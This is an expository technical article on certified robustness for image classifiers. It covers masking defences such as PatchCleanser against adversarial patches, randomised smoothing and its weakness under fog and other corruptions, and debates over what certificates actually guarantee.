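An adversarial patch can make the largest change possible in the l-infinity norm, since it can turn a black pixel white. A guarantee is still easy to obtain, because the defender can mask the patch. Whatever the patch contained, the attacked image is then identical to the clean image under the same mask. The defender therefore doesn't have to bound the network's response to a continuous range of inputs, which is the hard part of an l-infinity certificate. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but the number of possible positions is finite, and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels fits into an image of 224 by 224 in 37,249 places. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers all of them with 36 larger masks.

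### Early defences that searched for the patch

Two early empirical defences were designed to find and neutralise the patch. Digital watermarking blanks out regions where the loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Local gradient smoothing dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside a patch.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested watermarking and smoothing on ImageNet with patches of 42 by 42 pixels. Against an attack that ignored the defence, accuracy was 56% with watermarking and 78% with smoothing. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 13% and 14%, even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners. To account for watermarking, Chiang and colleagues used BPDA, the method that had broken PixelDefend. To account for smoothing, they included the smoothing step when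 they computed the gradient.

The first certified patch defence used interval bounds. It lets each pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1, keeps all other pixels at their exact values, and repeats the calculation for every patch position. Xiang and colleagues list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 47.8% clean and 30.8% certified for a patch covering 2.4% of the image, and call it computationally infeasible on ImageNet.

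Later certified defences used networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. This restriction also limits what the network can recognise. PatchGuard, the strongest of these defences on ImageNet, had 54.6% clean accuracy. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) instead hid each possible patch location and treated conflicting predictions as a sign of attack. It detects patches but does not recover the right label, so an attacker can force it to raise an alarm every time.

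### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser recovers a label and works with any classifier. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a set of masks such that at least one of them completely covers any allowed patch.
2. Apply each mask in turn and classify each masked picture. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep that mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time. If all these two-mask predictions match the dissenting label, return it.
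4. If no dissenting label passes this check, return the most common label from step 2.

The masks have to be larger than the patch because they don't start at every pixel. If they start every s pixels, a patch of width p may begin up to s − 1 pixels after the start of a mask, so the mask needs a width of

$$m=p+s-1$$

For a 32-pixel patch and six masks in each direction, s is 33 and m is 64, so each mask hides about 8% of the picture.

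To certify a labelled test picture x, the defender checks that the classifier f gives the correct label y under every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\quad\text{for all }i,j$$

The pairs include each mask with itself, which amounts to a single mask. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions. If all are correct, PatchCleanser returns y whatever the patch contains and wherever it is. The proof rests on the fact that any prediction made with the patch hidden is the same as on the clean picture, and is therefore y. There are three ways to return a label:

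- If the first round is unanimous, the label is y, because one of the masks covers the patch and gives y.
- If a dissenting label passes the second round, it is also y. Whichever mask stays in place, one of the second masks covers the patch and gives y, and all the predictions agree.
- Suppose the algorithm returns the most common label and it is wrong. The mask that covers the patch gave y, so it dissented. With that mask in place, every second mask also gives y, so the algorithm would already have returned y in step 3. This is a contradiction.

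The attacker may know everything about the classifier and the masks, since the proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the patch.

### An example with three masks

A patch two pixels wide can occupy nine positions on a strip of ten pixels. Mask A hides pixels 1 to 4, B hides 4 to 7, and C hides 7 to 10, so each position lies entirely inside one mask. If the strip shows a dog and the classifier answers "dog" under A, B, C, A+B, A+C and B+C, the strip is certified. This condition is demanding because A and C together leave only pixels 5 and 6 visible.

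The attacker now places a patch on exactly those two pixels. Mask B covers the patch, so every prediction that involves B is still "dog". The attacker can influence only the predictions under A, C and A+C.

Suppose the patch produces "cat" under masks A and C, while B gives "dog". "Cat" is the most common label, but adding A or C to B still gives "dog", so PatchCleanser returns "dog". Now suppose the patch produces "cat" only under A. "Cat" is now the minority label, and adding B to A gives "dog", so "cat" fails the check and PatchCleanser returns the most common label, "dog".

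### Accuracy on ImageNet

With a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the same transformer without the defence. Its certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image is 62.1%.

This is the clearest win for a certified defence so far. The certified 62.1% is more than four times the 13% and 14% that the two early defences kept under an informed attack. The networks and test images differed, so the strict test doesn't apply exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 48 points. A network adversarially trained on patches would be harder to beat, but Xiang and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

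The table shows results for a patch covering about 2% of the image, or 32 by 32 pixels. ViP is the strongest smoothing defence that *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists for this patch size. It classifies many partial views of the image and takes a vote. The worst-case mask training in the fourth row uses masks chosen to be especially harmful.

| Defence | Clean | Reported certified |
|---|---|---|
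| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ViP | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with worst-case mask training | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE, as run by Zhou and colleagues | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

The highest figure, 75.5% for *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is doubtful. CertMask uses a single round of masking in which exactly k masks cover any patch. If the predictions disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly k times. The paper proves that the masks cover every patch, but not that this voting rule withstands an attacker. In the ten-pixel example, where k is 1, a patch that produces "cat" under A and "fox" under C leaves three labels that each appear once, so the rule cannot pick out "dog". The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, which needs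 only one round because it only detects attacks. Until someone proves the voting rule sound, 64.9% is the best certified figure in the table.

The promised time saving is also questionable. The settings behind the 75.5% figure require 1,176 masked images by the paper's formula, more than PatchCleanser's full set of 666 mask pairs.

MRCert has a lower score because its task is harder. PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean picture with a known label, whereas a system in use receives pictures that may already contain a patch. If the classifier's prediction on the unmasked picture is used in place of the true label, Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser's check always fails when a patch has fooled the classifier on a certified picture. For example, the classifier predicts "cat" for the unmasked picture but "dog" when the patch is hidden. MRCert can certify such a picture if it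 finds one mask after which no three further masks change the prediction.

In a test on ImageNet pictures attacked with 16-pixel patches, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the pictures where the patch had fooled the classifier. PatchCURE, the masking defence in the comparison, certified none. Like the other methods, MRCert assumes that each input picture contains at most one patch.

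### Clean accuracy and computing time

Masking reduces clean accuracy much less than l-infinity certified training does. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser's transformer loses 0.3 points of clean accuracy, leaving 98.7%. The seven-layer network trained with MTL-IBP loses about 12 points at 2/255 and 37 at 8/255. The transformer is a far stronger network, so the accuracies are not comparable, but each loss is measured against an undefended network of the same design.

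Certification is also faster. According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCleanser certifies the ImageNet validation set in 38 to 40 hours, or about three seconds per image. The usual limit for interval-trained networks is 1,000 seconds per image.

In use, however, PatchCleanser is slower than an interval-trained network. The network makes predictions at normal speed, while PatchCleanser classifies at least 36 masked copies of every picture. PatchCleanser averaged 672 milliseconds per picture on ImageNet, compared with 17 for the undefended transformer. Using only four masks reduced the average to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

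*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) saves time by masking inside the network. The early layers run once and compute features that each depend on a small region of the image. Only the later layers run repeatedly, on masked features. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended transformer. Their certified accuracy is over 18 percentage points higher than that of earlier defences of similar speed, though lower than PatchCleanser's.

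### Larger, longer and scattered patches

The guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than the defender assumed, though the prediction may still be right. In the ten-pixel strip, a three-pixel patch on pixels 3 to 5 extends beyond both A and B, so no mask hides it completely.

Overestimating the patch size is safe, because masks made for a large patch also cover smaller ones, but it means fewer images can be certified. With 36 masks in each case, certified accuracy on ImageNet is 62.1% for a 32-pixel patch, 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy stays above 80% even at 112 pixels, so overestimating does little harm to accuracy on unattacked images.

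A patch's shape also matters, because a strip of 5 by 100 pixels covers no more than 1% of the picture but is too long for masks designed for a 1% square. Xiang and colleagues found six rectangles such that any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture fits inside at least one of them, and built masks for all six. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against squares alone. The same masks also cover an irregular patch if it fits inside one of the assumed rectangles.

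To defend against two patches, the classifier has to apply masks in pairs, and an image is certified only if the predictions are correct under every combination of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two square patches that each covered 1% of the image and 63.2% for one square patch that covered 2%, although the attacker controlled about the same number of pixels. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certifies no images against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more.

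An attacker can also scatter the changes over the whole picture. In *DorPatch*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary scattered stickers did not defeat PatchCleanser, because hiding some of them spoiled the attack. They then optimised scattered patches to keep working when partly hidden. These patches fooled PatchCleanser and could even produce the same wrong label under every pair of masks, in which case the wrong answer passed the certification check. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that one mask can hide the whole patch, but a user who relied on the certificate would be misled.

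### When the mask hides the object

A certificate against arbitrary patches also covers accidental obstructions, so a leaf or a lump of mud that fits inside the assumed patch cannot change the prediction on a certified picture. But the classifier has to recognise the object with two masks in place, each larger than the patch, which is hard when the object is small. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found higher certified accuracy for larger objects. Accuracy ranged from 100% for classes such as hamsters to 4% for classes such as screens.

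Traffic signs are an extreme case, because a small symbol in the centre often determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 photographs of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the pictures for a small network and 4.8% for a larger one. In the small network, a single mask near the border caused errors on about 3% of pictures, while one over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, since 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden.

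Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on pictures partly covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. The larger network's clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Xiang and colleagues had seen a similar effect on photographs of house numbers, where training with random masks raised one network's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. The proof works for any classifier, but the number of pictures it certifies can depend heavily on data augmentation, an empirical method.

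The training also raised the larger network's accuracy with PatchCleanser against actual patches from 74.6% to 85.7%, though the attack targeted the classifier without the defence. With normal training, the network had been slightly less accurate under this attack with PatchCleanser (74.6%) than without it (76.6%). All the patches were digital, and Saxena and colleagues did not separately test signs partly hidden by branches or snow.

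## Randomised smoothing on fog, frost and noise

Randomised smoothing can wrap any classifier, as PatchCleanser can, but it uses random noise instead of masks. Its certificates cover small l2 changes. The network inside learns to recognise objects through heavy noise, and in tests on corrupted pictures the method copes well with noise but badly with fog.

### A vote among noisy copies

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture and adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, so every pixel value moves by a random amount with standard deviation σ. An ordinary network f, the base classifier, labels the copies. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common label:

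$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the result. Suppose class A wins with a share p_A of the votes, and the runner-up B gets a share p_B. Then the answer stays the same for every change whose l2 length is below

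$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. It assumes nothing about f except the votes at x, so it has to allow for the base classifier that loses its majority fastest as the cloud moves. With two classes, that worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. A's share of the votes after the change is then

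$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 could cut A's share from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could cut it to 50%. Any other base classifier with the same votes at x keeps at least these shares for A after the same changes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f, because for any longer change some classifier with the same vote shares gives a different answer.

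Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a large network, so the program estimates them by sampling. It first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for the winner's true share. There is at most a 0.1% chance that this limit is too high, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. If the program classifies 90,000 of those 100,000 copies as A, the limit is about 89.7% and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. If the limit is 50% or less, the program abstains.

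Sampling also caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5, even if all 100,000 copies agree.

The program counts every vote that A did not receive as a vote for B. This is safe, but it discards information when the other votes are spread over several classes. If A receives 40% of the votes and the runner-up receives 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.15 at σ = 0.5, while the program abstains because A has no majority. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that using both shares helps most when σ is large and the votes are scattered across many classes.

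Smoothing was the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet images. At an l2 radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a subset of 500 images, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 57%. The much newer LipNeXt network certifies only 22.4% at that radius, but it avoids the sampling, which took 110 seconds per certificate for smoothing.

### Why the base network trains on noise

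The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean pictures would yield almost no useful certificates. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical l2 length of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28, which is more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. The noisy copies look nothing like the training pictures, so the network cannot be expected to label them correctly.

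Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on pictures with the same level of noise, so the size of the certificates depends on how well this data augmentation works.

More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) reports that classifiers trained this way had a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 76.6% at σ = 0.25, 65.7% at σ = 0.5 and 47.1% at σ = 1.

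### A slightly brighter picture is already out of range

Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 moves it by an l2 distance of

$$0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$$

A radius of 5.5 is more than eight times the one in the example and nearly three times the largest that the program could certify at σ = 0.5. Certifying it would require a σ of about 1.45 even with a unanimous vote, and clean accuracy is already below 50% at σ = 1.

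A certificate for the original picture therefore does not cover the brighter one, or the same scene in fog. But we can compute a new certificate for the smoothed classifier on the foggy picture, which covers small changes to that picture. The size of these new certificates has to be measured by experiment.

### Certified radii on corrupted pictures

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, used CIFAR-10-C to test three ways of training the base network, all with σ = 0.25. The first was plain training on noise. The second, SmoothAdv, adds adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier, and the third, MACER, adds a loss term that rewards large certified radii.

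They measured the average certified radius, or ACR. For N test pictures with correct labels yᵢ, it is

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(x_i)\cdot\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=y_i]$$

so a wrong answer counts as zero, and so does an abstention.

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies forming the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies forming the fine detail. Sun and colleagues sorted the 15 corruptions into three groups of five by the frequencies they mainly affect. The high-frequency group contains the three kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. The middle group contains the blurs and elastic distortion, and the low-frequency group contains brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow. The table gives ACR averaged over the five severities.

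| Test pictures | Noise training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| High-frequency group | 0.435 | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| Middle group | 0.353 | 0.427 | 0.436 |
| Low-frequency group | 0.301 | 0.325 | 0.344 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.477 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.443 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.381 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

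Fog cuts ACR by 57% to 59%, changed contrast by 66% to 70%, and frost by 25% to 30%. Increased brightness cuts it by only 5% to 13%, although a brighter picture lies far outside the original certificate, so distance from the clean picture is a poor predictor of how much ACR falls. On ImageNet, fog reduced the ACR of the noise-trained classifier from 0.600 to 0.013.

These results might have been specific to CIFAR-10-C, so Sun and colleagues also ran a Fourier test. They added a single wave pattern with an l2 norm of 4 to each test picture and measured ACR on 200 pictures for each pattern. All three classifiers kept large radii for high-frequency waves, but ACR was always below 0.3 for middle and low frequencies. Since every pattern had the same norm, the difference must come from the frequency.

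They trace the weakness to the training noise. In natural images, broad patterns are much stronger than fine detail, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The noise therefore swamps the detail but barely disturbs the broad patterns, which fog changes.

### Comparing radius with accuracy

Sun and colleagues also tested three empirically trained models on the same corruptions. One used AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered pictures, and another used the adversarial training that Kireev and colleagues designed for common corruptions. The third combined adversarial training with data augmentation. All three models stayed highly accurate in all three frequency groups and at every severity, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that the foggy pictures are not simply too hard to classify.

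The comparison is uneven because the three empirical models were among the best on CIFAR-10-C in the RobustBench leaderboard, while the smoothing methods were designed to defend against attacks. It also compares accuracies for the empirical models with radii for the smoothed classifiers.

The certified radius can shrink considerably while every prediction stays correct. If the top class's share of the votes drops from 99% to 90%, the radius at σ = 0.25 drops from 0.58 to 0.32. Part of the drop on fog is also unavoidable, because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pictures. If they halve every difference, a foggy cat is half as far from a foggy dog as the clear cat is from the clear dog, and even a perfect classifier could have only half the radius.

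Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR. The radius rises steeply as a vote approaches unanimity. At σ = 1, moving a picture's correct share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as moving another picture's share from 0 to 76%. A useless classifier that always gives the same answer can therefore achieve any ACR, given enough samples, because its votes are unanimous. With two equally common classes and more than 200 samples, it has a higher ACR than a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every picture correctly.

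Training methods have benefited from this steepness, perhaps without their designers intending it. In tests by Sun, Mao and colleagues, the newer methods raised the votes on easy pictures and lowered them on hard ones, compared with plain noise training. The team obtained the highest ACR yet reported on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard pictures during training and concentrating on the easy ones. They recommend publishing the whole distribution of vote shares instead of ACR.

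### The weakness in later tests

Jeong and colleagues found that fog lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as well as ACR, so the weakness is not just an effect of the measure, although accuracy falls less than ACR. They compared seven training methods at σ = 0.25, with 100 images for each corruption at each severity. The noise-trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.6% on clean images to 52.4% on fog and 39.4% on changed contrast. Its accuracy was 68% in the thinnest fog and 31% in the densest.

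All seven methods had an average certified radius (ACR) on fog of about half their clean value or less. Jeong and colleagues' own method, CAT-RS, did best overall, with the highest average accuracy over all 15 corruptions (70.1%, against 64.4% for plain noise training). During training, CAT-RS leaves the most difficult noisy copies out of the loss for pictures that the network often gets wrong under noise, and it searches for worse noise for pictures that the network always gets right.

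In the densest fog, CAT-RS has the higher ACR (0.104 against 0.078), but plain noise training has the higher accuracy (31% against 27%). The accuracy difference is only four pictures, but Sun, Mao and colleagues warn about this kind of disagreement between ACR and accuracy.

The same problem appears on handwritten digits. All seven methods classified over 99% of clean digits correctly at this noise level, but their accuracies on the fog images of MNIST-C were between 24.8% and 62.2%.

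Experiments with another defence suggest that the noise itself is the cause. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) describes a method that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with a generative model. The table gives its accuracy on two groups of corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The last row is for the smoothed classifier from Jeong and colleagues' tests, which uses a different network.

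| Model | Noise corruptions | Weather corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 42.4% | 86.2% |
| Same network, noise added (σ = 0.25), then cleaned | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| Same network, cleaned without added noise | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| Smoothed classifier (σ = 0.25) | 70.3% | 64.0% |

Adding noise before cleaning lowered this method's score on weather by about eight points and did not raise its score on noise. The undefended network did better on weather than either model that used added noise.

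Empirical training can produce a similar bias. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises earlier work which found that adversarially trained networks were sensitive to low-frequency noise, while ordinary networks were sensitive to everything else. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training at the usual radius slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Training against small or noise-like changes therefore seems to be enough to make a model weak in fog, even without a certificate.

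It is less clear how newer smoothing methods behave in fog. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) builds on a technique in which a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The classifier no longer has to be trained on noise from scratch, which removes one likely source of the bias. But the denoiser has to estimate the original image from a noisy copy, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that it often estimates the noise incorrectly. The paper calls the resulting errors in the cleaned copies "covariate shift", which is a separate problem from weather. The fog results described above come from classifiers trained directly on noise, so they don't show how well denoised smoothing would work in fog.

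### FourierMix

If noise training leaves a network sensitive to broad patterns, training could disturb those patterns too. FourierMix, a form of data augmentation by Sun and colleagues, does this as follows:

1. Split the training picture into waves, each with a strength and a position.
2. Multiply each strength by a random factor, between 0.8 and 1.2 at the mildest setting and between 0.4 and 1.6 at the strongest. Shift the positions by small random amounts.
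3. Turn the waves back into a picture and blend it with a geometrically altered copy of the original, for example a rotated one.
4. Repeat this three times, average the results with random weights, and blend the average with the original.
5. Add Gaussian noise, as smoothing requires.

The random factors change each wave in proportion to its original strength, so the strong, broad patterns change as much, relative to their strength, as the fine detail does.

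Sun and colleagues combine this with a two-level consistency penalty. The first level penalises the network for giving different predictions on noisy versions of the same altered picture, and the second for giving different predictions on different alterations of the same original.

The reported gains in average certified radius (ACR) over other training methods average 18.3% on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on shifted versions of CIFAR-100. The table separates the effects of the augmentation and the penalty on CIFAR-10.

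| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Low-frequency group | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.187 |
| Noise with a simpler consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.235 |
| FourierMix without a penalty | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.326 | 0.220 |
| AugMix with the two-level penalty | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.369 | 0.252 |
| FourierMix with the two-level penalty | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.275 |

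The full method raises ACR on CIFAR-10-C by 0.097 over noise training. A consistency penalty without FourierMix achieves 0.076 of that, so the augmentation accounts for only a small part of the overall gain. FourierMix matters more in the low-frequency group, where the penalty alone accounts for just over half of the improvement.

ACR on fog rises by almost half, from 0.187 to 0.275. But ACR on clean pictures also rises, and the full method's ACR is still 49% lower on fog than on clean pictures, compared with 59% lower for noise training. On ImageNet, adding FourierMix to a consistency penalty barely changes the average ACR over all corruptions, which goes from 0.395 to 0.399. ACR on ImageNet fog improves from 0.013 to 0.041, compared with 0.751 on clean pictures. Sun and colleagues chose not to report accuracy for their smoothed models, so we don't know how many more foggy pictures they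 classify correctly with FourierMix.

The gains extend to a separate set of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in CIFAR-10-C, on which ACR rose from 0.314 with noise training to 0.419 with the full method. Sun and colleagues also built 192 test sets that together cover the whole range of frequencies. On these, FourierMix beat AugMix by 11.8% on average for CIFAR-10, although a test based on Fourier noise may favour a training method based on Fourier changes. Adjusting the trained network to each corruption with a sample of 500 shifted images lowered ACR slightly, from 0.363 to about 0.356.

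FourierMix and smoothing complement each other. A smoothed classifier trained with FourierMix can give larger guarantees against attacks on foggy pictures, but the improvement in fog could only be measured, not proved.

### Certificates around wrong answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Position*, an opinion paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers have the correct labels, so they can leave out wrong predictions that were certified, but a deployed system doesn't have those labels.

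Their example is a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the votes on every input. At σ = 0.5, each input receives a certificate of radius 0.34. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier could receive certificates for all 10,000 test images while misclassifying 9,000 of them.

An attacked picture can have a certificate too. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat enough that the base network classifies most of its noisy copies as a dog, the program returns "dog" with a radius, as it would for a real dog. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not show whether an input has been attacked. They consider only a missing certificate reliable enough to act on.

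They add that certificates can help an attacker, since each one marks a region that is pointless to search. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A user may also misread a certificate in one norm as protection in another. The l2 radius of 0.64 from the earlier example guarantees protection against l-infinity changes of only about 3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image.

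Distribution shift makes certified errors more of a problem. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the noise-trained classifier in Jeong and colleagues' tests was right about three times out of four, so a user has some reason to trust a certified answer. In the densest fog, it got 69 of 100 pictures wrong or abstained on them. If, hypothetically, it abstained on 20 of those, it would have given the same kind of certificate to 49 wrong answers and 31 right ones.

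These studies do not report abstentions and certified errors separately. ACR counts both as zero, and certified accuracy leaves both out. The difference matters for a car in fog because only an abstention can trigger a warning.

### Replies from the defenders of certification

Even if an attacker altered a received picture, a certificate can show that the change did not affect the classifier's answer. Suppose the received picture x′ has a certified radius R, and the attacker cannot make changes larger than ε, where ε is less than R. The original picture x then lies within R of x′. The classifier gives the same answer everywhere within that radius, so it would have given x the same answer as x′.

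In the cat example, the attacker must therefore have changed the picture by at least the radius certified for "dog". If the threat model excludes changes that large, the error has another cause, such as fog or an ordinary mistake by the network. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is constant under bounded attacks, but object that real attackers need not stay within the bound.

The complaint about wrong answers also applies to every empirical defence. An adversarially trained network can be confidently wrong in fog, and its output does not show whether someone has tampered with the picture. Certified errors are therefore a reason to describe certificates accurately, not to choose an empirical defence instead. Accurate description is most of what Cullen and colleagues ask for. They fear "security theatre", in which users hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other precautions.

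Rejecting answers with small radii might avoid some certified errors. In Jeong and colleagues' figures, however, the average radius of correct answers (ACR divided by accuracy) is about 0.55 on clean pictures and 0.38 on fog, so a threshold strict enough to be useful would also reject many correct answers in fog. Attacked pictures may well have smaller radii, because they tend to lie near a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues note that no theory guarantees this. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) takes a related approach, combining the guarantee with an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

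Defenders can also change what the certificate covers. *GSmooth* (2022) randomises the settings of a transformation, such as the strength of a blur, instead of only the pixel values. The certified radius measures how far those settings can change, so it can include a blur that moves the picture a long way in l2 distance. The method also improved accuracy on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions tested, but the tests included only a subset of corruptions without random elements. The designer also has to know the transformation in advance and describe it mathematically, which is feasible for a rotation or a standard blur but much harder for real fog, which varies with distance, lighting and the scene.

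## Corruptions that were not in the training data

A designer who expects blurred pictures can train a network on them, or certify it against a blur with a known formula. Often, though, nobody knows in advance what the corruption will be. Benchmarks imitate this by testing networks on corruptions that were missing from their training. Certificates do not cover such corruptions, but certified training changes how a network behaves outside its certified set, and it could help or harm there.

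### Damaged digits

The digit test set MNIST-C contains 15 kinds of corruption. Some are familiar, such as noise, blur and fog. Others shift or rotate the digit, invert the pixels in a central stripe, or keep only the digit's outlines. Mu and Gilmer (2019) chose them from 31 candidates to get a varied set that lowers networks' accuracy but leaves the digits legible.

An ordinary network averaged 91.2% accuracy over the 15 corruptions, while three adversarially trained networks averaged only 78.9% to 81.1%, making more than twice as many errors. The table shows one of the three, trained with Mądry's method. The last column shows the ordinary network after further training on all the candidate corruptions except the one in that row.

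| Test digits | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on the other 30 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Average of the 15 | 91.2% | 80.1% | 92.6% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 95.0% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| Stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 95.8% |
| Shifted digit | 56.3% | 53.8% | 87.4% |

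The collapse on brightness probably comes from a shortcut, which is to round each pixel to 0 or 1. Almost every MNIST pixel is already close to one of these values. An attacker limited to changes of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at least 0.7, so rounding at 0.5 undoes the attack. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that found Mądry's network doing this. But brightening the whole image can push the background over the threshold, and the digit then disappears into it. Interval training would reward the same shortcut, because rounding turns the ranges [0, 0.3] and [0.7, 1] into single values.

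Training on other corruptions was not reliable either. Averaged over all 31 corruptions, it raised accuracy on the missing one only from 90.4% to 91.7%, while training on all 31 gave 98.0%. It helped a lot with shifted digits, perhaps because the other corruptions included rotation, scaling and shear. But it made the network worse on stripes, and it helped less with outlines than adversarial training did.

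### Certified training on the same digits

For CTBench, Mao and colleagues tested their seven-layer networks on MNIST-C. They compared ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training and the certified methods, at training radii of 0.1 and 0.3. None of the networks had been trained on these corruptions. Each network's score was its accuracy on corrupted digits divided by its accuracy on clean ones.

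Certified training scored higher than ordinary training on many of the corruptions, but it failed on brightness, as did adversarial training. It helped on outlines, where it did better than adversarial training, but it did worse than adversarial training on stripes. In Mu and Gilmer's results, however, adversarially trained networks gained on outlines and lost on stripes, so these patterns depend on the network and the details of training as well as on the general method.

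The training radius made little difference except in a few cases. The methods with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted digits. Certified accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a network's accuracy on digits corrupted by fog or blur.

Mao and colleagues write in their abstract that certified training "has the potential to improve out-of-distribution generalization", but their detailed findings are more mixed. They name brightness as the one exception to the improvement, but they also write that certified training either greatly raises the score or significantly lowers it, depending on the corruption. It tends to fail on corruptions where adversarial training does no better than ordinary training, so they suspect that these corruptions conflict with adversarial robustness in general.

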